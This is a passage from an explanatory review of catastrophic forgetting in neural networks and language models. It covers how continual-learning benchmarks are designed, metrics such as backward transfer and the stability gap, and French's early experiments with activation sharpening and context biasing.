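| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Context-dependent gating | 99.1% | cannot run | cannot run |
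| Replay of generated images | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| Training on all data so far | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

A network that is always right about the last pair of classes and always wrong about the other four pairs scores 20% on the class-incremental test. The same network would score about 60% on the domain-incremental test, because guessing between two answers for the other four pairs is right half the time. EWC therefore did little better than no protection on either test. Its task-incremental score was nearly perfect, but even ordinary training scored 87% when the network was given the task's identity.

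Task-incremental tests miss most of the damage that later training does to earlier tasks. In the class-incremental setting, training on 8s and 9s raises the scores of those two outputs and lowers the scores of the other eight. An image of a 1 may then score higher as a 9 than as a 1, but still higher as a 1 than as a 0. A test that compares only 0 and 1 counts this as correct. Farquhar and Gal checked this by training networks with ten shared outputs and masking the outputs for other tasks only at test time. Methods that had failed without the mask did well with it.

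Task-incremental tests often give each task its own output units, called a "head". Training on a new task then does not change the old heads' weights, so only changes in the shared hidden layers can cause forgetting.

Context-dependent gating makes the codes of different tasks overlap less by silencing a different random set of hidden units for each task. It needs the task label to know which units to silence, so it cannot be used for the other two questions. In the class-incremental test, if something else chose the task, a wrong choice would always give a wrong digit, because the right digit is not in the chosen pair. The overall accuracy would be the chance of choosing the right task times the accuracy within it. With five tasks and a random choice, 99% accuracy within each task would come to about 20% overall.

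A high task-incremental score for a method like this shows that separate units can store the tasks without damage, but not that the network can select the right units when they are needed. Top-k activation chooses units from the input alone, so researchers can test it on all three questions. Farquhar and Gal note that if the label is available, a separate network for each task would usually do better than a shared network.

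### What a realistic sequence needs

Farquhar and Gal argue that a test should meet five conditions: later tasks resemble earlier ones enough to cause confusion, all tasks share the same outputs, the network gets no task labels at test time, it cannot retrain on old tasks without limit, and there are more than two tasks. Their example is a Mars rover that drives onto new kinds of terrain. It uses the same motors everywhere, is not told which terrain it is on, and cannot practise on rock while crossing dust.

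Class-incremental split MNIST is the simplest standard test that meets all five conditions. In 2018, Farquhar and Gal knew of no method that did well under these conditions using only penalties to protect old weights. They repeated their experiments with Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures of clothing are harder to classify than digits. With shared outputs and no task labels, the methods ranked as they had on the digits. With a separate head for each task, the methods again performed much alike, so using harder pictures did not make this easier setup better at distinguishing them.

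Dropping some test conditions is more misleading than dropping others. When Farquhar and Gal let the networks cycle through the five tasks five times, the weak methods still did badly. But after only two tasks, a method that stored a few images looked as good as one that generated thousands, and the difference appeared only later in the sequence.

### Permuted pixels as an easy case for separate codes

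Permuted MNIST fails the condition that tasks should resemble each other. A scrambled 7 looks nothing like an ordinary 1, so a network is unlikely to confuse them. To measure this, Farquhar and Gal compared a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 with one trained on ordinary and then scrambled digits. Early in the second task, they calculated the entropy of each network's predictions, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and higher when it is spread out. The average was 0.453 for the scrambled digits but only 0.003 for the new digits, because the network put almost all the probability on digits it had already learned.

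These confident mistakes produce large gradients in the output layer, which overwhelm the penalties that protect old weights. The scrambled images produced much smaller gradients at first, so the penalties worked. But making the penalties up to 1,000 times stronger did not make the method work on split MNIST, so Farquhar and Gal concluded that the penalties must also have been pushing the weights in the wrong direction.

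Scrambling also favours methods that separate codes. Dissimilar inputs tend to share fewer active units anyway, so much of the separation would occur without any special method. In more natural sequences, the network has to separate things that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7. Permuted MNIST also obscures the drawback of separating codes. Its tasks share no strokes or shapes at the pixel level, so a network loses little by learning each one with different units. Hsu and colleagues similarly criticise random scrambling for removing shared features that a network could reuse. Their simple baseline methods generally scored at least as well on permuted MNIST as on split MNIST, although permuted MNIST had more tasks and more classes.

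One way around this is to control how similar the tasks are. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) scrambles the pixels within a square part of each image. A square 14 pixels wide covers a quarter of the image, and one 28 pixels wide covers all of it. Earlier work gave reason to expect the most forgetting between two tasks at intermediate similarity, a prediction that fully scrambled images cannot test.

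### Settings chosen in hindsight

Nearly every method has settings that researchers must choose, such as the strength of a penalty, the k in top-k activation or the share of units to silence. They usually run the whole task sequence many times with different values and report the best result. Van de Ven and Tolias object that this breaks the rules of continual learning, because it uses data from all the tasks to decide how to train on the first. They still chose settings this way, using the test images, to give the methods competing with replay their best chance.

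The choice of settings can change results a lot. EWC did well on one task-incremental test, where several other papers had reported poor results, because the researchers tried penalties several orders of magnitude stronger than usual. Hsu and colleagues also found a wide gap between EWC's best and worst settings. Baselines need to be tuned as carefully as the new method. Hsu and colleagues' unprotected network scored 93.5% on task-incremental split MNIST with Adam, a popular rule for setting the size of each training step, and 98.1% with another rule, Adagrad. The second score was slightly above their result for EWC.

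The best number of active units in a sparse code may depend on how many tasks there are and how similar they are. An experimenter who has seen the whole sequence has this information, but it would not be available to a system in use. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one sequence and report the results on another.

Pretraining on a large collection of photographs may also give a network useful features for cats and trucks before they first appear in split CIFAR-10. Freezing the pretrained layers, as Shen and colleagues did in their image tests of the fruit fly model, stops those features from changing as the network learns new tasks. Such tests measure how well the later layers keep tasks separate, but not whether a network could learn its features in sequence without forgetting.

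### Text sequences for language models

The same problem affects language models, which have trained on much of the public internet. The best-known early sequence for them consists of five text-classification datasets, including news articles and product reviews. A longer version adds ten more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, objected that these datasets were too easy and had become standard in instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. A model that seems to learn such a task may only be recalling it. Researchers still use the sequence. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) tests on all 15 datasets and on the TRACE benchmark.

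TRACE has eight tasks, each with 5,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. In the original order, the model learns to:

1. judge the stance of Chinese social-media posts
2. classify statements about monetary policy as hawkish or dovish
3. summarize city council meetings
4. complete Python code
5. answer school science questions
6. solve one kind of arithmetic problem
7. solve another kind of arithmetic problem
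8. simplify German news articles

*Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) also uses a second order that starts with the arithmetic and ends with the science questions. Running both orders helps show whether a result depends on which task comes last.

Wang and colleagues also tested abilities that the sequence does not teach. After training on TRACE, the score of a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Tests on the eight tasks alone would have missed this drop. Part of it may have come from the model learning to skip steps it needed, rather than from lost knowledge, because the arithmetic answers in TRACE are bare numbers without working.

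For TRACE, Wang and colleagues chose datasets that most models of 2023 had not been trained on. Those datasets have been public for years, so newer models may well have been trained on them. TRACE is still useful for studying codes, because the model's weights change from task to task and researchers can record the activity inside an open model before and after each task. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, which turns 4,096 activity values in the model's last layer into 32,768 features, few of which are active at once.

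### Task streams for agents

Most recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools and work in many steps. An agent can learn without changing its weights, either by keeping a record of its earlier work in its prompt or by writing notes and looking them up later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a test can contain a long history and still offer nothing to learn. If an agent is given a finished record and answers questions about it, the test measures recall.

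*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences built around facts that an agent can discover only by doing the tasks. In one of the six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. It can send up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that works out the naming scheme early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent must drop part of what it learned. The benchmark compares each score with that of the same agent starting afresh on every question, to separate learning from ability the model already had.

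Asawa and colleagues argue that researchers cannot build such a test by stringing together questions from existing benchmarks, because those questions are independent of each other and a strong model can do well without learning anything. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a similar point in coding, research and language tasks. It compares ordinary streams of tasks with streams in which later tasks are designed to reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. The ordinary streams did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones, while the linked streams showed clearer differences in how well agents learned. However, designed links guarantee that old experience is worth reusing, which real work often does not.

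Other benchmarks build their sequences differently:

- Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, put real software issues from each code repository in the order in which they arose.
- *AgentStream* (2026) turns existing agent benchmarks into streams that experimenters can configure.
- *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains, each with 100 linked subtasks of increasing difficulty.
- *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives an agent two basic tasks and then a harder one that builds on them.
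- *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses simulated office work with 19 applications, and in its main version an agent must pass each level to unlock the next.
- *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) makes every task a small machine-learning research project, in which the agent writes and runs its own code.

So far, researchers have learned little about sparse or non-overlapping codes from these agent tests. AGENTCL evaluates only memory outside the weights. Asawa and colleagues allow any kind of learning, but they tested commercial models with fixed weights, accessible only through the providers' interfaces. If the weights never change, the same input always produces the same code, and any forgetting must come from the agent's notes or the contents of its prompt. To learn about codes, researchers would have to run the stream on an open model and update its weights as it runs.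 That would be hard with Continual Learning Bench, because its tasks are too difficult for most small models.

Agents with fixed weights can still suffer a form of interference. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents that write rules for themselves based on feedback. A rule that helped with one family of tasks could make the agent worse at others if the agent retrieved it for every task. Across 27 task streams, agents did better when they retrieved each rule only for tasks in the family it came from. As with context-dependent gating, this requires a way to identify which family a task belongs to.

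## Scores for forgetting and new learning

A low final accuracy on an old task can mean that the network forgot the task or that it never learned it well. To tell these apart, researchers record test results in a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The diagonal entries R(j, j) give the accuracy on each task just after training on it, and the last row gives the accuracy on every task at the end.

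### Two learners with the same final average

Suppose two learners, A and B, each learn three tasks. Every task has two equally common answers, so an untrained network scores 0.50. A fresh network trained on only one of the tasks scores 0.96 on it.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after task 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| A after task 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| A after task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
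| B after task 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| B after task 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| B after task 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defined average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer from this matrix. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) added another measure of forgetting and a measure of intransigence, the failure to learn a new task as well as a reference network does. Each score is an average over tasks. In the formulas, T is the number of tasks, b(j) is an untrained network's accuracy on task j, and R*(j) is the reference network's accuracy on that task (0.96 in this example).

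| Score | Quantity to average | Over which tasks | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | R(T, j) | all | 0.787 | 0.790 |
| Backward transfer | R(T, j) − R(j, j) | all but the last | −0.245 | −0.015 |
| Forward transfer | R(j−1, j) − b(j) | all but the first | 0.075 | 0.030 |
| Forgetting | highest R(i, j) with i < T, minus R(T, j) | all but the last | 0.245 | 0.015 |
| Intransigence | R*(j) − R(j, j) | all | 0.010 | 0.160 |

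A's backward transfer, for example, is the average of 0.60 − 0.95 and 0.80 − 0.94. The final averages are nearly equal, but the learners have opposite problems. A learns each task almost as well as a fresh network and then loses much of it. B keeps nearly everything but learns less to begin with, and does worse on each new task than on the one before. The final average combines the two effects:

final average = average of the diagonal + (T − 1)/T · backward transfer

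This gives 0.95 − 0.163 for A and 0.80 − 0.010 for B. A network that learns nothing has zero backward transfer, so a low forgetting score means little without the diagonal.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results contain a similar near-tie. Their networks learned 20 rotations of the handwritten digits and saw each example once. An unprotected network finished with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08, EWC with 0.55 and −0.19, and a set of 20 separate networks, one per task, with 0.56 and 0.00. By the formula above, their average accuracies on tasks they had just learned were about 0.61, 0.73 and 0.56. The separate networks forgot nothing, but each had only a twentieth of the hidden units and learned its task poorly. The paper's own method stores some examples of every task and corrects any step that would raise the loss on them. Using one shared network, it reached an average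 accuracy of 0.86, far above that of the separate networks, with a backward transfer of +0.05.

### Differences in definition, and what averages hide

Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best earlier score because later training sometimes improves an old task before damaging it. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7 at first, then 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.5. The loss is 0.2 under backward transfer, which starts from 0.7, while their measure starts from 0.8 and gives 0.3. But the highest of several noisy scores is often high by chance, so their measure shows some forgetting even when accuracy only fluctuates.

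Papers also use the same name for different quantities. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) reverses the sign of backward transfer and divides by T instead of T − 1, so learner A would score +0.163. Forward transfer has at least three meanings. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use it for accuracy on a task before any training on it. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) mainly uses it for accuracy right after training on the task. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses it for accuracy right after training minus the accuracy of an independent network trained only on the same task. By this last definition, A scores −0.010 and B scores −0.185.

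Intransigence also depends on the reference network. Chaudhry and colleagues train theirs on the data from all tasks so far. In a class-incremental test, this is a fairer reference than a network trained only on the new task, which has no older classes to confuse with the new ones.

An unchanged average can hide losses that gains elsewhere cancel out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers question by question. A question that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards counts as forgetting, and the reverse counts as backward transfer. They also correct for guessing. If accuracy is p before and q after, on questions with m options, lucky guesses alone should produce apparent forgetting of

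(1 − p)/(m − 1) · (1 − q)

If a model guessed at random on two-option questions both times, it would seem to forget a quarter of them. The correction reduces this to zero.

Even a network that forgets nothing and learns new material normally can do worse than one that trains on everything together. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) randomly divided image datasets into four parts and trained a network on one part after another. They saved a copy of the network after each part, so nothing was lost, and trained a single read-out on the codes of all four copies. The read-out still did worse than a network that kept training on all the data so far. Hess and colleagues argue that some useful features emerge only when a network sees the different parts together. A network that uses entirely separate units for each task would have the same limitation.

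### Relearning, overlap and pairwise interference

Other measures are meant to reflect more of what happens inside the network. The oldest is savings in relearning, which Hermann Ebbinghaus used to study human memory in 1885. The network learns task 1, then task 2, then task 1 again, and the score is how much faster it learns task 1 the second time. The score can be high even if the network got every question on task 1 wrong just before relearning it.

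Activation overlap goes back to French. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, use the sum of products from the single-step interference formula and divide it by the number of units, n:

overlap(a, b) = (1/n) · Σ_i φ_i(a) · φ_i(b)

Pairwise interference measures the effect itself. The experimenter takes one training step on input b and records how the loss on input a changes:

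interference(a, b) = loss on a after the step − loss on a before it

The value is positive if the step on b did damage and negative if it helped. In the four-unit example, the step on the new input moved the old output from 1 to 0.25, so the old input's loss rose from 0 to ½ · 0.75², or about 0.28. *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues, 2020) uses the same name for the cosine of the angle between the two inputs' gradients, which is 0.5 in this example. The cosine depends on the overlap but not on the size of the error, and it does not show whether the step helped or harmed.

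### Four optimisers under four measures

Ashley and colleagues tested whether these measures agree by comparing four optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes plain gradient steps. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to each new one, RMSProp divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines momentum with RMSProp's scaling.

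Ashley and colleagues first tested a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on the handwritten digits 1 to 4. The network learned 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then each pair once more. It saw each example only once, and moved on when its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. A second test did the same with pictures of clothing. In two other tests, networks learned to predict how long a simulated car would take to climb a hill (Mountain Car) or a double pendulum would take to swing up (Acrobot). These two have no separate tasks, so only the measures of overlap and pairwise interference apply. Ashley and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimiser, then ran every test with 500 random seeds.

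The table ranks the optimisers from least forgetting (1) to most (4). Retention is accuracy on the first pair after the network has mastered the second.

| Test | Measure | SGD | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Retention | 2 | tied 3 | 1 | tied 3 |
| Digits | Relearning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Digits | Activation overlap | tied 1 | tied 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Digits | Pairwise interference | 1 | tied 3 | 2 | tied 3 |
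| Mountain Car | Activation overlap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mountain Car | Pairwise interference | 4 | tied 1 | 3 | tied 1 |
| Acrobot | Activation overlap | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Acrobot | Pairwise interference | 2 | 1 | tied 3 | tied 3 |

In Mountain Car, Adam scores worst on overlap but ties for best on pairwise interference, where SGD scores worst. On the digits, SGD took 106 steps to learn the first pair and only 52 to relearn it. Adam took 83 steps to learn it and 136 to relearn it, so relearning was slower than learning from scratch. In the clothing test, every optimiser's retention was below 0.001, so retention could not be used to rank them, but relearning speed still could. SGD took 58 steps to learn and 76 to relearn, while Adam took 60 and 153.

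Ashley and colleagues conclude that studies should report both retention and relearning, and that SGD is generally safer than Adam where forgetting is a risk. The retention ranking needs some caution because it matches how quickly the optimisers mastered the second pair of digits: RMSProp took 100 steps, SGD 121, Adam 162 and momentum 192. The faster optimisers had fewer steps in which to damage performance on the first pair.

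On the digits, RMSProp produced more overlap than SGD but also better retention, so Ashley and colleagues concluded that overlap alone cannot explain forgetting. Their conclusion follows, but the comparison is a weak test of whether overlap matters, because interference also depends on the step size and the error, and changing the optimiser changes both. Their measure of overlap also rises when activities get larger, even if the two codes share no more units than before.

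### Testing at every step

The accuracy matrix has one row per task, so it misses what happens between the end of one task and the end of the next. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply when a new task begins and then partly recovers, and they named this drop the stability gap. They measure it with minimum accuracy, which takes each earlier task's lowest accuracy since the network finished learning it and averages these values. Worst-case accuracy adds the current task, k:

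worst-case accuracy = (1/k) · accuracy on task k + (1 − 1/k) · minimum accuracy

On 20 tasks made from small photographs, a network that replayed stored examples had a final average accuracy of 32.9% but a minimum accuracy of 0.5%. Its accuracy on each earlier task had dropped to almost zero at some point after it learned that task. Testing only every thousand steps gave a minimum accuracy of 3.6%, because most of the lowest points fell between tests.

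De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the gradients. When a new task starts, the network already does well on the replayed examples, so they produce almost no gradient, and the new task alone determines the first updates. The replayed examples produce large gradients again only after those updates have worsened performance on the old tasks. Replay therefore works partly by reteaching the network what it has just lost. EWC has a similar weakness, since its penalty is zero until the weights have moved.

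Continuing to train on earlier tasks does not remove the stability gap, a sharp drop in performance after a task switch. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents on three versions of a simple balancing task that differed only in how the agent's observations were transformed. The agents kept practising all earlier versions, yet all four learning algorithms showed the drop after at least one switch. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the largest gaps with Adam and momentum, which keep moving in the old direction and overshoot when the task changes. This overshoot can't be the whole cause, because Pusch and colleagues found the gap even when they reset the optimiser at each switch. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found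 that phasing in the new task gradually makes the drop much smaller.

The gap between final average accuracy and minimum accuracy grows when tasks are less alike. De Lange and colleagues rotated digits by a further 10° or 80° for each of three tasks. The larger rotation lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. A network that can classify upright digits can already classify most digits tilted by 10°, so it makes few errors on the new task and its weights change little. At 80° the errors are much larger. Dissimilar inputs also tend to share fewer active units, which should reduce forgetting, but the larger errors can outweigh this.

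### Spurious forgetting

A network can fail at an old task even though it still has most of the knowledge the task requires. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were gone, they retrained copies of the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Since the retraining did not include the tested facts, a correct answer had to come from knowledge the model still had. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy from step 150 and to 96% for the copy from the end of training on the new people.

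Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that recall of old facts can partly recover without any old data. They trained a model on new facts whose answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, and recall of old facts with answers from the other part collapsed. That recall partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, but later declined slowly and permanently.

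They traced this to overlap, using a small model where the codes of any two facts share a common part. The strength of this common part, α, is roughly the overlap between the codes. Learning the new facts shifts the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α, and this shift favours the new answers. There is no collapse when α is zero. The shift leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact, so reversing it restores those facts. The slow decline comes from the parts of the codes that are specific to each fact. These overlap only weakly, but the changes add up and alter each old fact differently, so the loss lasts. In a larger model trained on invented biographies, subtracting the common shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

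A linear probe can show whether the loss occurred in the network's codes or in its read-out. After later training, the experimenter freezes the network, trains a new read-out on its codes with the old task's data, and measures that read-out's accuracy. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari and colleagues, 2022) compares the probe's accuracy before and after the network learns a new task. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls a fall in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting and a fall in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting. In its image tests, replaying a small number of stored examples was enough to prevent deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more. Pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting.

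Even when a probe succeeds, overlap may still have caused the forgetting, because overlap can do all its damage in the read-out weights, which the probe replaces.

### Testing whether low overlap is the cause

Final accuracy, backward transfer and the stability gap measure forgetting, and activation overlap measures its supposed cause. Testing whether overlap causes forgetting requires measuring both in the same networks, in an experiment that changes the overlap while keeping the rest of the training the same.

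Ghiassian and colleagues tested sparse inputs on Mountain Car. They replaced the car's position and speed with tile coding, which lays eight shifted grids over the possible values and activates the one cell in each grid that contains the current state. Only 8 of the 128 inputs are active at once. The networks learned faster than with the raw position and speed, and their gradients pointed in less similar directions. But tile coding also makes the problem easier to learn, so the faster learning may not come from reduced interference.

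In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an agent first learned to cross one room and then moved to a second room, where the best route ran the opposite way. A neural network lost its skill in the first room, while a linear read-out on tile coding, which used completely separate features for the two rooms, kept it. The two learners differed in more than overlap, however, since the tile code was fixed and the neural network's code could change.

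A stricter test would compare pairs of inputs within a single network. It would record each pair's overlap, train the network for one step on one input and measure the change in loss on the other. If overlap drives forgetting, pairs that share more of their active units should interfere with each other more, given errors of similar size. Dividing the overlap score by the total activity of one code would prevent sparsity alone from lowering it. Showing that the effect matters over a whole task sequence would also require evidence that networks with low overlap have better backward transfer than networks with high overlap that learned each new task equally well.

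## Experiments on small networks in the 1990s

Researchers in the early 1990s could test whether overlap causes forgetting by changing a network's hidden codes and seeing whether it forgot less. French did this in 1991 by adding one step to ordinary backpropagation that made the codes sparser.

### Activation sharpening

French's measure of overlap, for codes a and b in a layer of n units, is

overlap(a, b) = (1/n) · Σ_i min(a_i, b_i)

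His method for lowering it, activation sharpening, raises the activity of the k most active hidden units a little and lowers all the others. Activities in these networks lie between 0 and 1, and the rule is

- for the k most active units: new activity = old + α · (1 − old)
- for all other units: new activity = old − α · old

French set α, the sharpening factor, to 0.2. With k = 1, the code (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) becomes (0.68, 0.40, 0.32, 0.24). This sharpened code is only a target, and the network has to change its weights to move toward it. Each training cycle therefore has five steps:

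1. Feed the input forward to the hidden layer and record the code.
2. Calculate the sharpened version of that code.
3. Treat the difference between the two as an error, and use backpropagation to adjust the weights between the input and the hidden layer.
4. Feed the input forward again, this time all the way to the output.
5. Adjust all the weights for the output error, as in ordinary training.

A unit with almost no activity hardly changes its outgoing weights, so a sharpened item mostly alters the weights of its few active units. Sharpening should also protect the incoming weights. In the S-shaped units common at the time, the slope at activity a is a · (1 − a). This is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when a is 0.05 or 0.95, so pushing activities toward 0 or 1 shrinks both parts of the kernel.

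The new item's code has to become sharp before learning the item causes much forgetting. French therefore combined a fairly large sharpening factor with a low learning rate. In preliminary experiments, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting.

French's test network had eight inputs, eight hidden units and eight outputs. It learned eleven associations between input and output patterns, then a twelfth. French then picked one of the original eleven and counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn it. The table gives his averages over 20 runs. The last two columns are calculated for idealised codes in which exactly k randomly chosen units are on.

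| Units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn | Distinct codes available | Average share of active units in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 330 | | |
| 1 | 81 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 53 | 28 | 25% |
| 3 | 175 | 56 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 326 | 70 | 50% |
| 5 | 346 | 56 | 62.5% |

Relearning slowed down again when three or more units were sharpened, because the codes overlapped. Two codes with five active units out of eight must share at least two of them, and two codes with six must share at least four. With more than five units sharpened, the network did significantly worse than with ordinary training. French also measured the overlap among the eleven original codes, and it generally rose and fell with the relearning time.

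Sharpening two units worked better than sharpening one, although one should give the least overlap. With one active unit there are only eight codes for eleven associations, so some associations would have to share a code. French suggested choosing the smallest number of active units, k, that provides more codes than there are inputs, which is two here. If the number of inputs is unknown, he suggested setting k to roughly the logarithm of the number of hidden units, based on earlier work on interference in associative memories. He did not report how much results varied between runs, so the difference between 81 and 53 may be partly chance.

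Even in the best case, sharpening made the old association quicker to relearn but did not preserve it. When French first tested the old association, the network "invariably did very badly", with an average error above 0.5 on outputs that range from 0 to 1. He did not report how long the networks took to learn the associations initially, so some of the improvement could come from sharpened networks learning everything faster.

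### Congressional voting records

The networks and datasets in these early tests were tiny. French (1994) tried sharpening on a larger dataset in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, and sharpening made forgetting worse.

French trained a network with 16 inputs, ten hidden units and one output to identify 50 members of the US Congress as Democrats or Republicans from their 1984 voting records. He then invented ten "mavericks", who voted like one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. After learning the mavericks, the network had completely forgotten the original 50, and French measured how long the network took to relearn them.

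This is a severe test. The mavericks' votes resemble those of members the network has already learned, so their codes overlap heavily with old ones. The required answer is the opposite, so the error is also large. Interference depends on the product of overlap and error. In a summary of a 1993 workshop, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French likewise reported that forgetting is worst when high overlap combines with a large output error.

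Networks with very sparse codes took significantly longer to relearn the records than a network with ordinary training. Sharpening four of the ten units brought relearning time back down to that of the ordinary network, but gave no benefit over ordinary training.

French's first explanation was a shortage of distinct codes. If sharpening leaves one active unit out of ten, the layer has only ten codes, and a network that must learn fifteen categories will struggle or fail. In his smallest example, a network with two hidden units must learn three associations. An ordinary network learns them easily using intermediate activity levels, but if only the codes (0, 1) and (1, 0) are allowed, two associations must share a code and the network cannot learn all three. Murre (1992) had already warned in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* that sharpened networks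 often fail to learn even a single list, because codes within the list overlap.

A shortage of codes is a weak explanation for the voting network, though. The network has only two possible outputs, and members of the same party can share a code without harm. The mavericks may need separate codes, but even two active units out of ten allow 45 codes.

The second explanation fits better. French averaged the hidden codes for Democrats and for Republicans over 100 runs with two units sharpened. The overlap score was low only because most units were inactive for both parties. Most of the activity fell on the same few units for both. Training on the mavericks changed the weights of those units, which disrupted the network's answers for both parties, and few other active units could compensate.

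The overlap formula hides this problem. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so

overlap = ½ · (average activity of a + average activity of b − average difference between them)

A method can therefore lower the score just by making the codes less active. French concluded that the important measure is separation, meaning how much the codes differ. High separation guarantees low overlap, but not the reverse. On this view, sharpening worked in 1991 because it also happened to increase separation. French called separation a very good predictor of forgetting, but the 1994 paper gives no measurements of how well it predicts.

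### Context biasing and prototype biasing

French's next method, context biasing, pushes codes apart without making them sparse. The network remembers the previous item's code and its target. For each new item, French calculates d, the fraction of the target's digits that differ from the previous target. Each hidden unit then gets a new target activity:

- if its activity is at least as high as for the previous item: new activity = old + dβ · (1 − old)
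- if its activity is lower than for the previous item: new activity = old − dβ · old

The biasing coefficient β is usually 0.2 or 0.5. As in sharpening, the network then adjusts the weights leading into the hidden layer to bring the code closer to this target. Sharpening compares a unit with the other units in the same code, whereas context biasing compares it with its own activation on the previous item.

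Suppose the previous code was (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), the new one is (0.7, 0.4, 0.5), and the two items have opposite targets, so d is 1. With β = 0.2, the new target code is (0.76, 0.32, 0.60). Each unit's activity is now further from its value in the previous code, and two of the three units are more than half active. If both items had the same target, d would be zero and the new code would not change.

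On the voting records, context biasing cut relearning time by more than 50% compared with ordinary training. The average codes for the two parties used the whole hidden layer under both methods, but they differed clearly with context biasing and only a little with ordinary training. Networks trained with context biasing also learned the original records somewhat faster.

In one preliminary experiment, French presented all the Republicans and then all the Democrats, and relearning times stayed about the same. This is surprising, because consecutive targets in that order differ only where the parties change, so the rule rarely applies. Something other than repeatedly pushing consecutive items apart may have contributed to the benefit.

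Context biasing also separates items by their answers. This helps with the mavericks, who look like one party and belong to the other, but it requires a target for every item and does not help with two tasks that share the same answers. In the usual version of permuted MNIST, for example, an ordinary 7 and a scrambled 7 have the same target, so context biasing would not separate them.

French described a related method, prototype biasing, at the 1993 workshop. A second network learns a typical hidden code, or prototype, for each target. The method pulls the main network's code for a new item toward the prototype for its target and pushes it away from the previous item's code, by an amount that depends on how much the two targets differ. French reported that this also produced well-separated codes that used many units, and that forgetting fell significantly.

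Robins (1998), in *Solutions to the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem*, objected that sharpening and context biasing do not stop new items from disrupting old ones, but only shorten the retraining afterwards. In a task sequence the old data never return, so the network has no chance to relearn them, however quickly it could.

### Separation through pretraining and replay

McRae and Hetherington pretrained a network on many random examples from the same structured domain as the later tasks, such as words, which combine a limited set of letters in regular ways. When the network then learned new items in sequence, it forgot almost nothing. According to the workshop summary, Hetherington found that the pretrained network's codes for new items overlapped less than an untrained network's, although no rule required this.

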